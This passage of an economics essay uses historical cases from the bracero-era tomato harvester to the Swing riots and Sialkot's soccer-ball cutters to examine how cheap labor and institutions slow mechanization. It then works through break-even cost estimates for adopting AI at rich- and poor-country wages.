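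The model also explains how farmers can lose workers without wages rising. Suppose growers have 1,000 acres of tomatoes and need four workers per 10 acres to pick by hand, or two with a machine. With 350 workers, they can pick 750 acres by hand and 250 by machine. If 100 workers leave, they can still harvest the whole crop by picking 250 acres by hand and 750 by machine. While both methods are in use, the wage stays near the break-even wage, at which hand and machine picking cost the same. If the wage rose above that, more growers would switch to machines and need fewer workers.

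Scarce labor can therefore cause mechanization even when wage records do not show the scarcity. That does not answer the wage objection to Allen's explanation for the invention of the spinning jenny, though. Before Hargreaves, yarn merchants had no machine to switch to, so a shortage of spinners should have raised what merchants paid them.

### The tomato harvester

Growers of tomatoes for canning and sauce did have a machine to switch to. Invention & Technology's *UC-Blackwelder Tomato Harvester* dates the project to 1942, when Jack Hanna, a plant scientist at the University of California, Davis, saw that growers would need tomatoes bred for machines. A harvester that cuts down the whole plant can pick it only once, while workers can return for fruit that ripens later. *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010) reports that Hanna selected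 plants that set their fruit at about the same time and had tomatoes firm enough to withstand rough handling.

The engineer Coby Lorenzen began working with Hanna on a harvester in 1949. UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* recounts that the machine still needed a good way to get the fruit off the vine, and that another Davis engineer provided one in the late 1950s. After a successful test on a California farm, the Blackwelder company agreed to manufacture the harvester.

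Adoption was slow at first and then extremely fast. The California figures below come from The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* for 1961, de la Peña (2013) for 1963 and 1968, and Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) for 1965.

| Year | Harvesters in use | Share of the crop picked by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1963 | about 60 | 1% |
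| 1965 | 232 | about 25% |
| 1968 | over 1,450 | 95% |

Vegetable Growers News puts the 95% mark at 1970 rather than 1968, but even that is fast compared with the tractor's adoption. The number of harvesters roughly quadrupled from 1963 to 1965, while their share of the crop rose about twenty-five-fold. Growers must have been using each harvester much more heavily, or the harvesters must have improved.

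The end of the bracero program is the most likely cause of the sudden change. UC Davis' *Tomato harvester* explains that hand picking was cheap and efficient when the project started, but by 1963 growers feared losing 80% of their cheap pickers. Clemens and colleagues found no similar jump in harvester use in Ohio, which the end of the program did not affect.

The money the machine saved is harder to estimate. Clemens and colleagues cite a 1967 estimate that it roughly doubled the harvest per worker, while Invention & Technology reports that it cut harvesting costs by half. These cannot both be true of the same machine at the same wage, because doubling output per worker would halve the wage bill, but the grower would still have to pay for the machine. The larger saving probably came from later models that needed fewer workers.

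Like the reaper, the tomato harvester was worth buying only above a certain acreage. De la Peña writes that its price reached $200,000 and that it needed flat land and steady irrigation. Many small growers went out of the tomato business, and production moved from the Sacramento area toward Fresno.

Cheap labor delayed the adoption of the tomato harvester but did not prevent its invention. Hanna and Lorenzen could do most of their work while braceros were plentiful because they worked at a public university and did not depend on selling machines. The project began during a wartime labor shortage, which may have given Hanna the idea, but it took nearly twenty years to produce a machine that growers could buy. If he had started in 1964, no harvester would have been ready for the growers who lost their pickers.

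### Crops without a workable machine

Clemens and colleagues list asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus and melons among the many other crops for which no comparable machinery was available when the braceros left. They tracked the output of nine important bracero crops. Growers could buy machines for tomatoes and cotton, and output of those crops fell only modestly and soon recovered relative to states that had used fewer braceros. Growers could only partly mechanize sugar beets, and output fell further and for longer. Five of the other six crops had large and lasting declines.

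Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) reports the economist Donald Wise's estimates that California's winter melon acreage fell by 26%, production by 23% and total employment by 22%. Employment and production fell by almost the same proportion, so growers had responded to the shortage by growing fewer melons, with about as much labor per melon as before.

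Wise also estimated that melon workers' wages rose by 67% and that growers hired many more Americans. Clemens and colleagues found neither effect, but they measured statewide averages for all farm work, in which a large increase for a few crops could be hard to detect. In their model, wages for a crop that has no machine can rise until growers are better off planting something else or leaving the land idle.

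Wise estimated that melon prices rose by only 6%, too little to cover much of the increase in labor costs, which helps explain why growers cut back. A 67% wage increase gives growers a strong reason to want a harvester, but the machine would still have to pick soft fruit without bruising it.

### Patents for the affected crops

Inventors did start working on these problems after 1964. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) used a computer search to match 2,563 American harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 with 16 crops. Before the program ended, foreign workers did between 2% (tobacco) and 55% (lettuce) of the seasonal work on these crops. For each additional percentage point of foreign labor, a crop's patents rose by about 3.3% after the program ended. A crop with a foreign share 16 points higher, roughly one standard deviation, gained nearly three extra patents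 a year, compared with an earlier average of about four.

San also checked whether the crops that had used braceros would have attracted more inventors anyway. Before 1965, patents for those crops had not been rising faster than patents for others. He found similar effects when he used each crop's distance from Mexico, based on where it was grown, to predict its use of foreign workers.

The increase in patents was largest for the tasks that needed the most labor. Harvesting took about half of the labor for an average crop, and harvesting patents rose by 3.1% for each percentage point of foreign labor. Cultivating took about a quarter, and the corresponding increase was 0.9%. For working the soil, which took about 15%, San found no clear effect. This fits Acemoglu's theory that scarcity encourages inventions that replace workers, although San used the amount of labor in each task as a proxy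 and did not judge whether each invention saved labor.

Patents rose almost immediately and reached their new level within three or four years, which is very fast for research that starts from nothing. San inferred that some inventions had been nearly ready before the shortage, which gave their inventors a reason to finish or patent them. But the increase lasted at least 15 years, so he thinks most of the effect came from new inventions.

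This is some of the best evidence for the strong form of the cheap-labor claim. It comes from a sudden policy change, and San compared crops rather than places, which avoids the problem that neighboring farmers can buy the same machine. But patents don't always lead to working harvesters. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign workers of any crop in the study, and sixty years later crews still cut most of it by hand.

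Farm owners lost money despite the new technology. San found that, in states that had used braceros, land values fell in the counties most exposed to the end of the program and stayed lower into the 1980s. He also inferred that if early AI systems replace workers and push down wages, they reduce the reward for inventing more labor-saving AI. That effect would be weaker for AI that makes workers more productive, since such AI doesn't necessarily lower wages.

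Growers who still depend on hand labor have mostly looked for new workers while they wait for machines. The United States has another guest-worker program for farms, H-2A, and the number of jobs the Labor Department certified under it rose from about 48,000 in 2005 to about 385,000 in 2024. In October 2025 the department changed how it sets the program's minimum pay, which lowered the rate for many jobs. The Kennedy administration, by contrast, raised minimum pay for guest workers in 1962. Lower pay for guest workers makes harvesting by hand less expensive, so it is harder for robot makers to offer growers a machine that saves money.

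## How slavery, guilds, riots and labor contracts slowed machines

The rule on guest workers' pay affects the adoption of machines by changing wages, and slavery worked partly in the same way. Other institutions can slow adoption even where labor isn't cheap. Craftsmen, laborers or rulers may block a machine because it threatens their income or power, and the people who would have to use it may leave it idle because they get no share of what it saves. A rise in wages helps to tell these cases apart. Employers should start buying machines if cheap labor was the only obstacle, but higher wages may change very little if a guild has outlawed the machine or if it would leave the workers who operate it worse off.

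### Slavery and the cotton gin

American planters took up the cotton gin almost at once. Eli Whitney's machine, patented in 1794, pulls cotton fiber through slots too narrow for the seeds. With it, one person could clean about fifty times as much cotton in a day as by hand. *Tools and Technology*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that cotton replaced tobacco as the South's most valuable crop within about ten years. According to Clark and Miller, so many people pirated the gin that Whitney struggled to make money from it.

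Slavery didn't discourage planters from using gins, because a gin made each slave more valuable. Before the gin, a planter who bought another field hand soon had more raw cotton than his workers could clean. With the gin, he could sell whatever the new hand picked, and British mills kept buying more. In Acemoglu's terms, the gin was strongly labor complementary, even though it greatly reduced the labor needed for each bale.

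Baptist (2019), in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, points out that enslaved people did everything except the ginning without machines, from clearing the forest to delivering the bale. This was partly because nobody had a machine that could pick cotton, but the South also lagged behind the rest of the country in using large farm machinery in general.

In *Slavery, the Supply of Agricultural Labor, and the Industrialization of the South* (1976), the economist Heywood Fleisig argued that slavery could slow the adoption of machines even if slaves weren't cheap. He assumed that its only effect was to let a farmer get more workers than his family could supply. Suppose a family can harvest 20 acres and cannot find anyone to hire. A machine that lets them harvest 40 acres, at a profit of $15 an acre before the cost of labor, is worth up to $300 a year to them. A slaveholder could harvest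 the same 20 extra acres with two more slaves. If each costs him $100 a year in upkeep and lost interest, he will pay no more than $200 a year for the machine. When many farmers are slaveholders, the market for farm machinery is smaller, and so is the reward for inventing it.

Planters also had other ways to get more from each worker. In *Cotton Pickin*, Olmstead and Rhode describe how planters selected and spread cotton varieties that yielded more and were easier to pick. Baptist puts more weight on violence, since overseers set each picker a daily quota and whipped those who fell short. Both the new varieties and the violence lowered the cost of picking a pound of cotton by hand, so a picking machine would have had to be cheaper to compete.

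But slavery cannot fully explain why that machine arrived late, because growers kept picking cotton by hand for eighty years after the United States abolished slavery in 1865.

### Serfs who lost what they gained

Russian serfs were also bound labor, but their case suggests a different problem. In 1858 they made up 43% of the rural population of European Russia. They owed their landlords labor or payments, and a landlord who noticed a good harvest could demand more the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a serf raises his harvest from 100 sacks to 110 by working harder. If the landlord then raises the serf's dues by 10 sacks, the serf gains only in the first year and must keep up the extra effort for nothing. If the dues are fixed, he gains 10 sacks every year.

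Russia freed the serfs in 1861, after losing the Crimean War, and fixed what they owed. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, compared provinces where most peasants had been serfs with provinces where few had, allowing for the different trends in each. They estimate that abolition raised grain harvested per unit of seed by 16.5% in an average province, about as much as 39 years of ordinary progress, and raised industrial output by 48%. The farming gain appeared only in provinces where landlords had been unable to commit to fixed dues, which points to the ratchet effect.

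The land reform that followed emancipation reduced the gain by strengthening village communes. Many communes periodically redistributed land among households, so a peasant who improved a field might lose it. The version published in 2018 describes the result of emancipation as a "significant but partial catch up" with the provinces that had relied on free labor.

This is only indirect evidence about machines, because Markevich and Zhuravskaya measured harvests and industrial output. They note that large estates probably had better access to credit and new technology than freed peasants did, so serfdom may have helped some landlords mechanize. The study does show that bound labor, whatever that labor costs, can hold back production because workers don't benefit from improvements.

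### Sharecropping and the cotton picker

After the American Civil War, many Southern landowners divided their plantations into plots and let a family work each one for a share of the crop. Cotton needed many workers twice a year, first for weeding and then for picking. A planter who dismissed workers after the weeding might not find others in time for the harvest, so planters hired families for the whole year.

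The economist Warren Whatley argued that these contracts made it pointless to mechanize one job at a time. Suppose a plantation has ten families, and each spends 60 days weeding and 60 days picking. A machine that does half of the weeding saves 300 days of work, but the planter still needs all ten families for the harvest and owes them the same share of the crop, so L in the break-even formula is zero. Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, added that landlords who found hired labor expensive let out more land in small tenancies, which nobody could mechanize, so higher wages did not have their usual effect of encouraging landlords to buy machines.

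In a second article, *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* (1987), he argued that the contracts also delayed the invention of the cotton picker. Inventors had been trying to build one. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes how Angus Campbell of Chicago built his first picker in 1889 and took improved versions south every year for two decades, but never got the cotton clean enough. International Harvester, the farm machinery company, took up the problem in the 1920s.

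Whatley's own figures suggest that the price of labor mattered too. He assumed that a mechanical picker cost $1,500, lasted ten years and cost $5 a bale to run, with interest at 6%. Owning it therefore cost about $204 a year. Picking a bale by hand cost $16.29 in the late 1920s, so the machine would have saved $11.29 a bale and paid for itself on a farm that produced 18 bales a year. In the 1930s, when engineers were getting close to a working machine, the Depression cut pickers' pay by more than half, and hand picking cost only $7.29 a bale. The machine would then have saved $2.29 a bale, and a farm would have had to produce 89 bales a year for it to pay for itself.

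International Harvester began commercial production of the mechanical cotton picker in 1948. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, used how fast it then spread to test whether Southern institutions had held it back.

| Region | Year machines first picked 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 1953 | 14 |
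| Southeast | 1960 | 9 |

The Delta states started mechanizing only two years after the West, and the Southeast seven years after the Delta. The Delta and the Southeast had similar schooling, racial laws and relations between landowners and workers, so if these had been the main obstacle, both regions should have started well after the West and at about the same time. Heinicke and Grove attribute the order mostly to growing conditions. Western farms had nearly twice the yield of southeastern ones, and the dry climate let a machine work four times as many hours in a season, so the cost per pound was lower.

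They did not find that higher picking wages consistently sped up adoption, but this is weak evidence against the idea that cheap labor slows mechanization. As machines spread, growers needed fewer pickers and wages fell, so low wages were partly a result of adoption. In *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe*, Devin Jerome (2020) found that planters in the Yazoo-Mississippi Delta began to organize for mechanization when Black workers moved away in large numbers and labor costs rose.

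Heinicke and Grove accept that institutions may have weakened the incentive to invent the picker, and they think Whatley's argument applies mainly to invention. That is hard to test because the low-wage region that used annual contracts was also the main market for the machine.

### Guilds and the ribbon loom

Workers who expect to lose their living to a machine can stop it by having it banned or by breaking it. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, note that fear of losing work has led to attacks on machines and inventors for centuries. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, write that before modern economic growth this fear often created political barriers to new technology.

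In many European towns the barrier was a guild, an association of craftsmen with the legal right to decide who could practice a trade and how. The historian Stephan Epstein defended guilds in a 1998 article, arguing that they enforced apprenticeship contracts. This gave masters some assurance that an apprentice they had trained for years would not leave as soon as he became useful. Skills therefore survived and improved, and traveling journeymen carried them from town to town. Epstein accepted that guilds sometimes opposed machines that replaced skilled labor, but thought they welcomed improvements that made skill more valuable.

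The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie disagrees. In her study of the worsted weavers of Württemberg, and later in *The European Guilds* (2019), she argued that guilds existed mainly to secure profits for their members by keeping others out. They excluded most women and Jews, however skilled. Apprenticeship also worked in places and trades without guilds, so it did not depend on them. In her view, whether a guild accepted or fought a new technique depended on whether its members gained from it.

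The two disagree less about labor-saving machines than about guilds in general, since both expect a guild to resist a machine that makes its members' skills worthless. They differ over how often guilds did this and whether it worked. The ribbon loom, which let one person weave several ribbons at once, provides evidence for both views. Marx writes in *Capital* that ribbon weavers in Leiden rioted against it in the seventeenth century and that the Dutch authorities restricted its use. The Holy Roman Emperor outlawed it throughout Germany in 1685, and the senate of Hamburg had one burned in public. But a later emperor had to renew the ban in 1719, presumably because people were ignoring it. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

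Basel, which lay outside the Empire, let its merchants use the loom from about 1670 and became one of Europe's main producers of silk ribbon. German weavers then had to compete with cheap ribbon whether or not their own towns allowed the loom, so a ban could protect their jobs only as long as the authorities also kept out the ribbon.

### Luddites and threshing machines

English craftsmen had less help from the authorities. After a crowd in Blackburn broke Hargreaves's spinning jennies in 1768, he moved to Nottingham and kept using jennies there. When rioters destroyed larger spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, the county's magistrates reasoned as the council in Basel had. They resolved that driving the machines out would only send them to another county, and that a national ban would send them abroad.

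The Luddites, named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, broke machines in the Midlands and the North mainly between 1811 and 1813. Not all of them opposed new technology. Knitters in Nottinghamshire attacked stocking frames, a type of machine already two centuries old, because some employers were using them to make shoddy goods at low wages. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth with heavy shears, attacked a new machine that threatened to replace them. They had relied on a 1551 law against an earlier finishing machine, the gig mill, but Parliament repealed the law in 1809.

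The government made breaking machines a capital crime, sent about 12,000 soldiers and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The croppers reported in a petition to Parliament that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817. Clothworkers in the west of England had resisted machines for longer and with more success, but over the same decades their region lost much of its trade to Yorkshire.

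Farm laborers had more success resisting the threshing machine. Threshing by hand supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020) report in *Rage against the Machines* that horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began the Swing riots, named after Captain Swing, the fictitious signatory of their threatening letters. The riots spread to 45 counties, and by the end of the year rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines.

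Caprettini and Voth used the same kinds of records as the study of naval recruitment to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes where they found a machine and 13.6% of those where they found none. To test whether the machines caused the riots, they compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer before then.

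This method gives an estimate of more than six extra riots for each additional machine, which seems far too high. The sources missed most of the machines, and this inflated the estimate. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a machine, only 36 had advertised one. If the sources recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine. In parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as elsewhere.

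This evidence shows only that machines caused riots. To argue that riots also stopped machines, historians rely mostly on Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for some time. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though judges commuted most of them. Yet many farmers gave up their machines without resisting, and some magistrates in Norfolk publicly advised them to do so.

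Farmers probably gave in because the machines no longer saved them much. The wars had ended, workers were plentiful again, and parishes taxed farmers to support laborers who had no work. A farmer who replaced a man with a machine might still have to pay part of the man's keep. Caprettini and Voth cite an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many laborers "thrown upon him" that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough.

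The threat of violence also raises the break-even wage. If rioters have a one-in-ten chance of destroying the hypothetical $20,000 machine in any year, the yearly cost of owning it rises from 20% of its price to 30%, and the break-even wage rises from $10,000 to $14,000. An employer who pays a wage of $30,000 will still buy the machine and perhaps hire a guard, but one who pays $12,000 will not. Riots are therefore most likely to succeed where labor is cheap. Even the rioters' success against threshing machines didn't last much more than a decade or two, since by the 1840s makers were entering steam-powered ones in agricultural competitions.

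### Rulers who fear losing power

Workers can seldom stop a machine for long without the support of the state, and a ruler may have his own reasons to provide it. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson explain these reasons in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). New technology may make a country richer but weaken its rulers, for example by enriching their rivals or bringing discontented workers together in cities. In their theory, the rulers likely to block it are those who are strong enough to do so but insecure enough to want to. A ruler who faces strong competition for power doesn't block it because rivals would replace him, and one whose position is completely secure has no need to.

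Blocking new technology is riskier when a country faces foreign threats, because a backward country may lose a war. Acemoglu and Robinson use Russia as an example. Egor Kankrin, finance minister until 1844, opposed railways and thought they encouraged unnecessary travel. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War showed how far it had fallen behind, and the government then freed the serfs and built railways on a large scale. The example is imperfect because Tsar Nicholas I had approved a line from St. Petersburg to Moscow in 1842, long before the war.

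In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson describe how Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent to William Lee, an English clergyman who invented the stocking frame in 1589, supposedly because the machine would make beggars of her subjects. They think she feared unrest. As with Vespasian and the columns, the evidence for the ruler's motive is poor, and her refusal did not keep the machine out of England for long. Lee took it to France, and after he died his brother brought it back. The Midlands had more than 20,000 frames by the time the Luddites began to break them.

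Competition between states does not always favor machines, because a ruler at war may also want to avoid unrest at home. But it gives inventors somewhere else to go and lets states see what their neighbors gain from machines. A ban lasted only if the authorities enforced it across the whole market, which few European governments could do.

### The soccer-ball makers of Sialkot

A firm can also fail to use a profitable technology that nobody has banned. Sialkot, a city in Pakistan, produces about 30 million soccer balls a year. Most balls consist of 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a worker cuts from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die that works like a cookie cutter. Hexagons fit together with little waste, but pentagons leave gaps, and cutters were wasting 20 to 24% of each sheet.

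Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, designed a die that arranged the pentagons more tightly, so a cutter could get at least 272 from a sheet instead of about 250. The researchers estimated this would lower the total cost of a ball by about 1%, in an industry where profits averaged 8%. At the median firm, the saving would cover all the costs of switching in 43 days.

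In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random and showed the cutters how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When the researchers asked 18 firms for their main reason for not using it, ten said their cutters were unwilling.

The cutters had good reason to oppose the new die. More than 90% of firms paid them by the piece, and the die slowed them down, at least while they were learning to use it. A cutter who worked a fifth more slowly at the same piece rate lost a fifth of his pay, while the owner kept all the savings on material. Some cutters therefore misled their employers. One told the owner that the die gave him only two to four extra pieces per sheet, after privately telling the researchers that it gave him 10 to 12.

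In September 2013 the researchers divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups and reminded both of the die's benefits. At each firm in one group, they also offered a cutter $150 and a printer $120, about a month's pay, if the workers showed the owner that they could use the die well. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of these firms in the payment group had adopted it, and none in the other group had.

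The numbers are small, but the difference is statistically significant even by tests designed for small samples. Atkin and colleagues doubt that the payment worked simply by covering the cost of switching, because that cost was too small to explain why so few firms had adopted the die. They also point to a large firm that bought 40 dies without having received a free one. Unusually for Sialkot, it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus.

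Owners could have solved the problem by compensating cutters for any lost pay. At the median firm, the die saved about $149 a month per cutter, roughly what a cutter earned, so the owner would still have gained. Atkin and colleagues could not tell whether owners had failed to think of changing the pay system or had found it too much trouble for a 1% saving.

### Whether institutions matter only through the wage

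Sialkot is the clearest case in which an institution slowed a technology without making labor cheap. Cutters' pay was less than 1% of the cost of a ball. The new die saved material but used slightly more labor, so low wages should have made it more attractive. Sialkot is an imperfect comparison for labor-saving AI because the die did not save labor, so the cutters feared a temporary loss of pay rather than the loss of their jobs. Workers whom a machine would replace have more reason to resist, and a month's pay would probably not persuade them.

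The ribbon loom is also a fairly good case for separating the effect of institutions from that of cheap labor. It spread in Basel while it was illegal in Germany, and nothing suggests that ribbon weavers' wages differed enough between the two places to explain this. Russian serfdom shows that bound labor can lower output through poor incentives, but not whether those incentives kept out machines.

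The American South gives more support to the view that institutions matter mainly because they set the wage. In Fleisig's model, slavery reduces the demand for machines only because it gives farmers another way to get workers. Whatley's argument about annual contracts implies instead that more expensive labor would not have led planters to mechanize. But after the Mississippi flood of 1927, in a region where such contracts were common, planters who lost their workers bought more machinery than their neighbors. The contracts may have slowed this response but did not prevent it.

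The threshing machine falls between these cases. Laborers blocked it by force, but they succeeded when cheap labor and poor relief had left farmers with little to lose by giving up the machines. If the machines had saved a lot of money, farmers would probably have defended them as the Yorkshire mill owners did. An employer can also pay workers to accept a machine if it saves more than they lose, which is in effect what the researchers did in Sialkot. That is much harder when a guild, a crowd or a government opposes the machine, because no single employer gains enough to compensate everyone who could stop it.

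## What AI costs compared with low wages

Even when no guild, crowd or contract can stop an employer from adopting AI, he has to ask Jerome's question, "will it pay?" The fee for using an AI model is often a small part of the cost. The employer also has to pay for adapting the model to the job, connecting it to his other software, checking its work and covering the mistakes that get through. Some of these costs are the same in Lagos as in London, while others are lower where wages are lower.

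### The parts of the bill

K, the purchase price in the break-even formula, includes the cost of building or adapting a system. Even if a general model already exists, a manufacturer may have to collect thousands of labeled photographs and pay engineers to train the model to recognize its parts. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that such customization makes AI too expensive for many firms. Much of the cost is engineers' pay, so it should be lower in a poor country. But the pay gap between rich and poor countries is probably smaller for engineers than for clerks, because good engineers can work for foreign companies.

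World markets set most of the cost of running a model. Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices at Amazon and Microsoft, which charge 10% more for versions restricted to American data centers. A firm in Nairobi therefore pays about the same as a firm in New York. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports no significant difference between the United States and China in the price of a given amount of computing, though it could have missed a small one.

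Low wages reduce part of the cost of connecting a model to a firm's accounts, email and customer records. Local programmers charge local rates, but foreign software companies often don't lower their license fees for poor countries.

Checking is local labor, so it reduces L, the amount of labor saved. Suppose a task takes h hours by hand and v hours to check when AI does it, and everything except labor costs a per task. AI pays when

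wh > a + wv, or equivalently w > a / (h − v)

where w is now an hourly wage. If a is $1 and the task takes an hour by hand, the break-even wage is $2 an hour when checking takes 30 minutes and $10 when it takes 54. Low wages make checkers cheap, but they make the work that AI replaces cheaper by the same proportion. If checking takes as long as doing the task, AI loses money at any wage.

Some errors cost less to fix where wages are low, such as a wrong address that a clerk has to retype. But a firm that pays the wrong supplier may lose as much money in a poor country as in a rich one, and that loss belongs in a.

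### Vision systems at American wages

The most detailed cost estimates are for computer vision, software that classifies or interprets images. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 414 visual tasks in American businesses. The researchers asked people familiar with each job how accurate a worker had to be, estimated the cost of an equally accurate system, and compared that cost with the pay for the task. Automation was worth its cost for tasks that made up 23% of the total pay.

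Engineering was the largest obstacle for small firms. Svanberg and colleagues put its cost at $1,765,000 for a six-month project plus $242,840 a year for maintenance, before data and computing costs. In their example, a bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The engineering alone would cost about $630,000 a year, given their assumed five-year lifespan and 5% discount rate.

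A bakery company would need about 220 bakers at that wage to cover the engineering. If bakers earned $4,800, it would need about 2,200, or about 730 if local engineers cost a third as much and their pay made up the whole engineering bill. Low wages therefore do not rule out such a system, but a firm must be larger for the system to pay for itself.

Running the system costs very little by comparison. Svanberg and colleagues budgeted 40 cents for computing per hour of human work replaced, which is below nearly any hourly wage. They considered this an upper limit because one processor could classify almost 14,000 images a second. They also assumed a case with free data, free computing and a much smaller engineering team, which cost $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year. Even then, the share of pay worth automating rose only to 49%.

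Li and colleagues found a figure of about 11% for firms acting alone, which is less than half as high. This is surprising at first, because the option of partial automation gives a firm another way to save money.

Other changes in the method probably explain the difference. Li and colleagues counted only the visual part of each task. A truck driver who inspects a vehicle also listens to the engine and feels the tires, which a camera cannot do, so a vision system saves less of the driver's time. The study also allowed for tasks that need several models. Inspecting the truck, for example, takes about 20 separate visual checks, such as whether there is enough oil. Both changes make it harder for a single firm to recover its costs.

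Accuracy is also expensive in their model. For a task with two possible answers, such as "working" or "not working," a small system saved 80% of the labor in the visual part. A larger one saved 91% but used four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times the size. For a task with 500 possible answers, the small system saved 35% and the larger one 75%. A firm may therefore do best to buy a moderately accurate system and leave the hardest cases to a person.

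Sharing a system between firms matters much more than any of these details. Li and colleagues estimate that automation would be worth its cost for 96.7% of the pay if all the firms in an industry group used the same system for a task, and for 99.6% if the whole economy did. The earlier study's figure for an economy-wide system was 88%.

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms could share systems so widely. Software that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, and firms may refuse to give their data to an outside supplier. They also thought general models were unlikely to replace specialized ones entirely. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs, and no general model was likely to recognize every part.

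This last objection is weaker now. GPT-6.2 Sol accepts images and up to about a million tokens, so the manufacturer could send it a customer's photograph with pages from the parts catalog. If the model is accurate enough, the firm avoids most of the training cost and pays per request. The estimates for single firms, which rely on costs and survey answers from around 2023, are therefore probably too low for tasks that general models can now do. They may still be about right for a factory that needs its own cameras and very few errors.

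### Why firm size matters as well as wages

*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which firms pay to adapt AI to each task. A firm pays this cost once per task, whether 10 workers do the task or 10,000. AI can therefore be cheaper than workers in a large firm and more expensive in a small one, even if both pay the same wage.

They estimate that scale explains about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over workers. Their model projects that vision AI will reach 23% of American firms by 2035, but those firms will employ 60% of workers because large firms adopt first. (This 23% has no connection with the 23% of pay in the earlier study.)

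Wages would probably matter more in a comparison between countries than between American jobs, since an American clerk may earn 20 times as much as one in a poor country. Many firms in poor countries are also small, which makes it hard to separate the effect of low wages from that of size. A shop with three employees in Dhaka might not buy a custom system even if it paid New York wages. Brookings expects large organizations with many well-paid workers doing the same task to adopt AI first, and low-wage tasks to follow as costs fall.

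### Shops without cashiers and automated sewing

Equipment also adds to costs because a company has to buy and repair it for each shop or factory, while it can use the same software in all of them. Some shops in several rich countries use cameras and software to record what customers take and let them leave without stopping at a checkout. Such shops are rare in developing countries, where cashiers earn much less than the sensors, software and maintenance would cost.

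Machines that cut and sew cloth automatically have existed for decades, but garment factories in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Vietnam seldom use them because they cost more than the workers. The factories could usually get the power, skills and other inputs the machines need.

Suppose an automated sewing line costs $100,000 and does the work of four people. Interest and wear come to 20% of the price each year, and running costs are $5,000. The line then costs $25,000 a year, so the break-even wage is $6,250 a year. A factory that pays $2,000 should not buy it. If the factory runs three shifts, the same line replaces 12 people. Running costs rise to $15,000, while interest and wear stay at $20,000 if the extra use does not wear the line out sooner. The break-even wage falls to about $2,900, which is still more than the factory pays. To break even with three shifts at a wage of $2,000, the line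 would have to cost about $45,000.

Sewing is a less straightforward example than the checkout, because clothing companies can move production. A European company that finds local sewing workers too expensive can order shirts from Bangladesh instead of buying machines. The makers of sewing robots therefore have to compete with Bangladeshi wages, plus shipping and tariffs, even for European customers. Supermarkets cannot move their shops abroad, so high local wages give them a stronger reason to automate.

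### A clerical task in a rich and a poor country

Office software does not need a new machine for each worker, so its break-even wage can be far lower. In a hypothetical example, a firm processes 100,000 supplier invoices a year, and a clerk takes six minutes to read each one and enter it in the accounts. A clerk costs $30 an hour in the rich country and $1.50 in the poor one.

GPT-6.2 Sol uses 5,000 tokens of input, including the firm's instructions, and 1,000 tokens of output to process an invoice. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that costs two cents. A clerk then takes a minute to check the result. Connecting the model to the accounts costs $10,000 a year, or 10 cents an invoice. One invoice in 100 has an error that a clerk working by hand would not have made. Each error costs the firm $5, which averages five cents per invoice processed.

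| Cost per invoice, in cents | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk without AI | 300 | 15 |
| Model | 2 | 2 |
| Checking by a clerk | 50 | 2.5 |
| Connecting the model to the accounts | 10 | 10 |
| Extra errors | 5 | 5 |
| Total with AI | 67 | 19.5 |

The rich-country firm saves more than three-quarters of its costs, but the poor-country firm loses 4.5 cents an invoice. For each invoice, the model, integration and errors cost 17 cents wherever the firm is, and AI saves five minutes of labor, so the break-even wage is $2.04 an hour. A free model would lower it only to $1.80. Cheaper integration or fewer errors would help the poor-country firm more than cheaper tokens.

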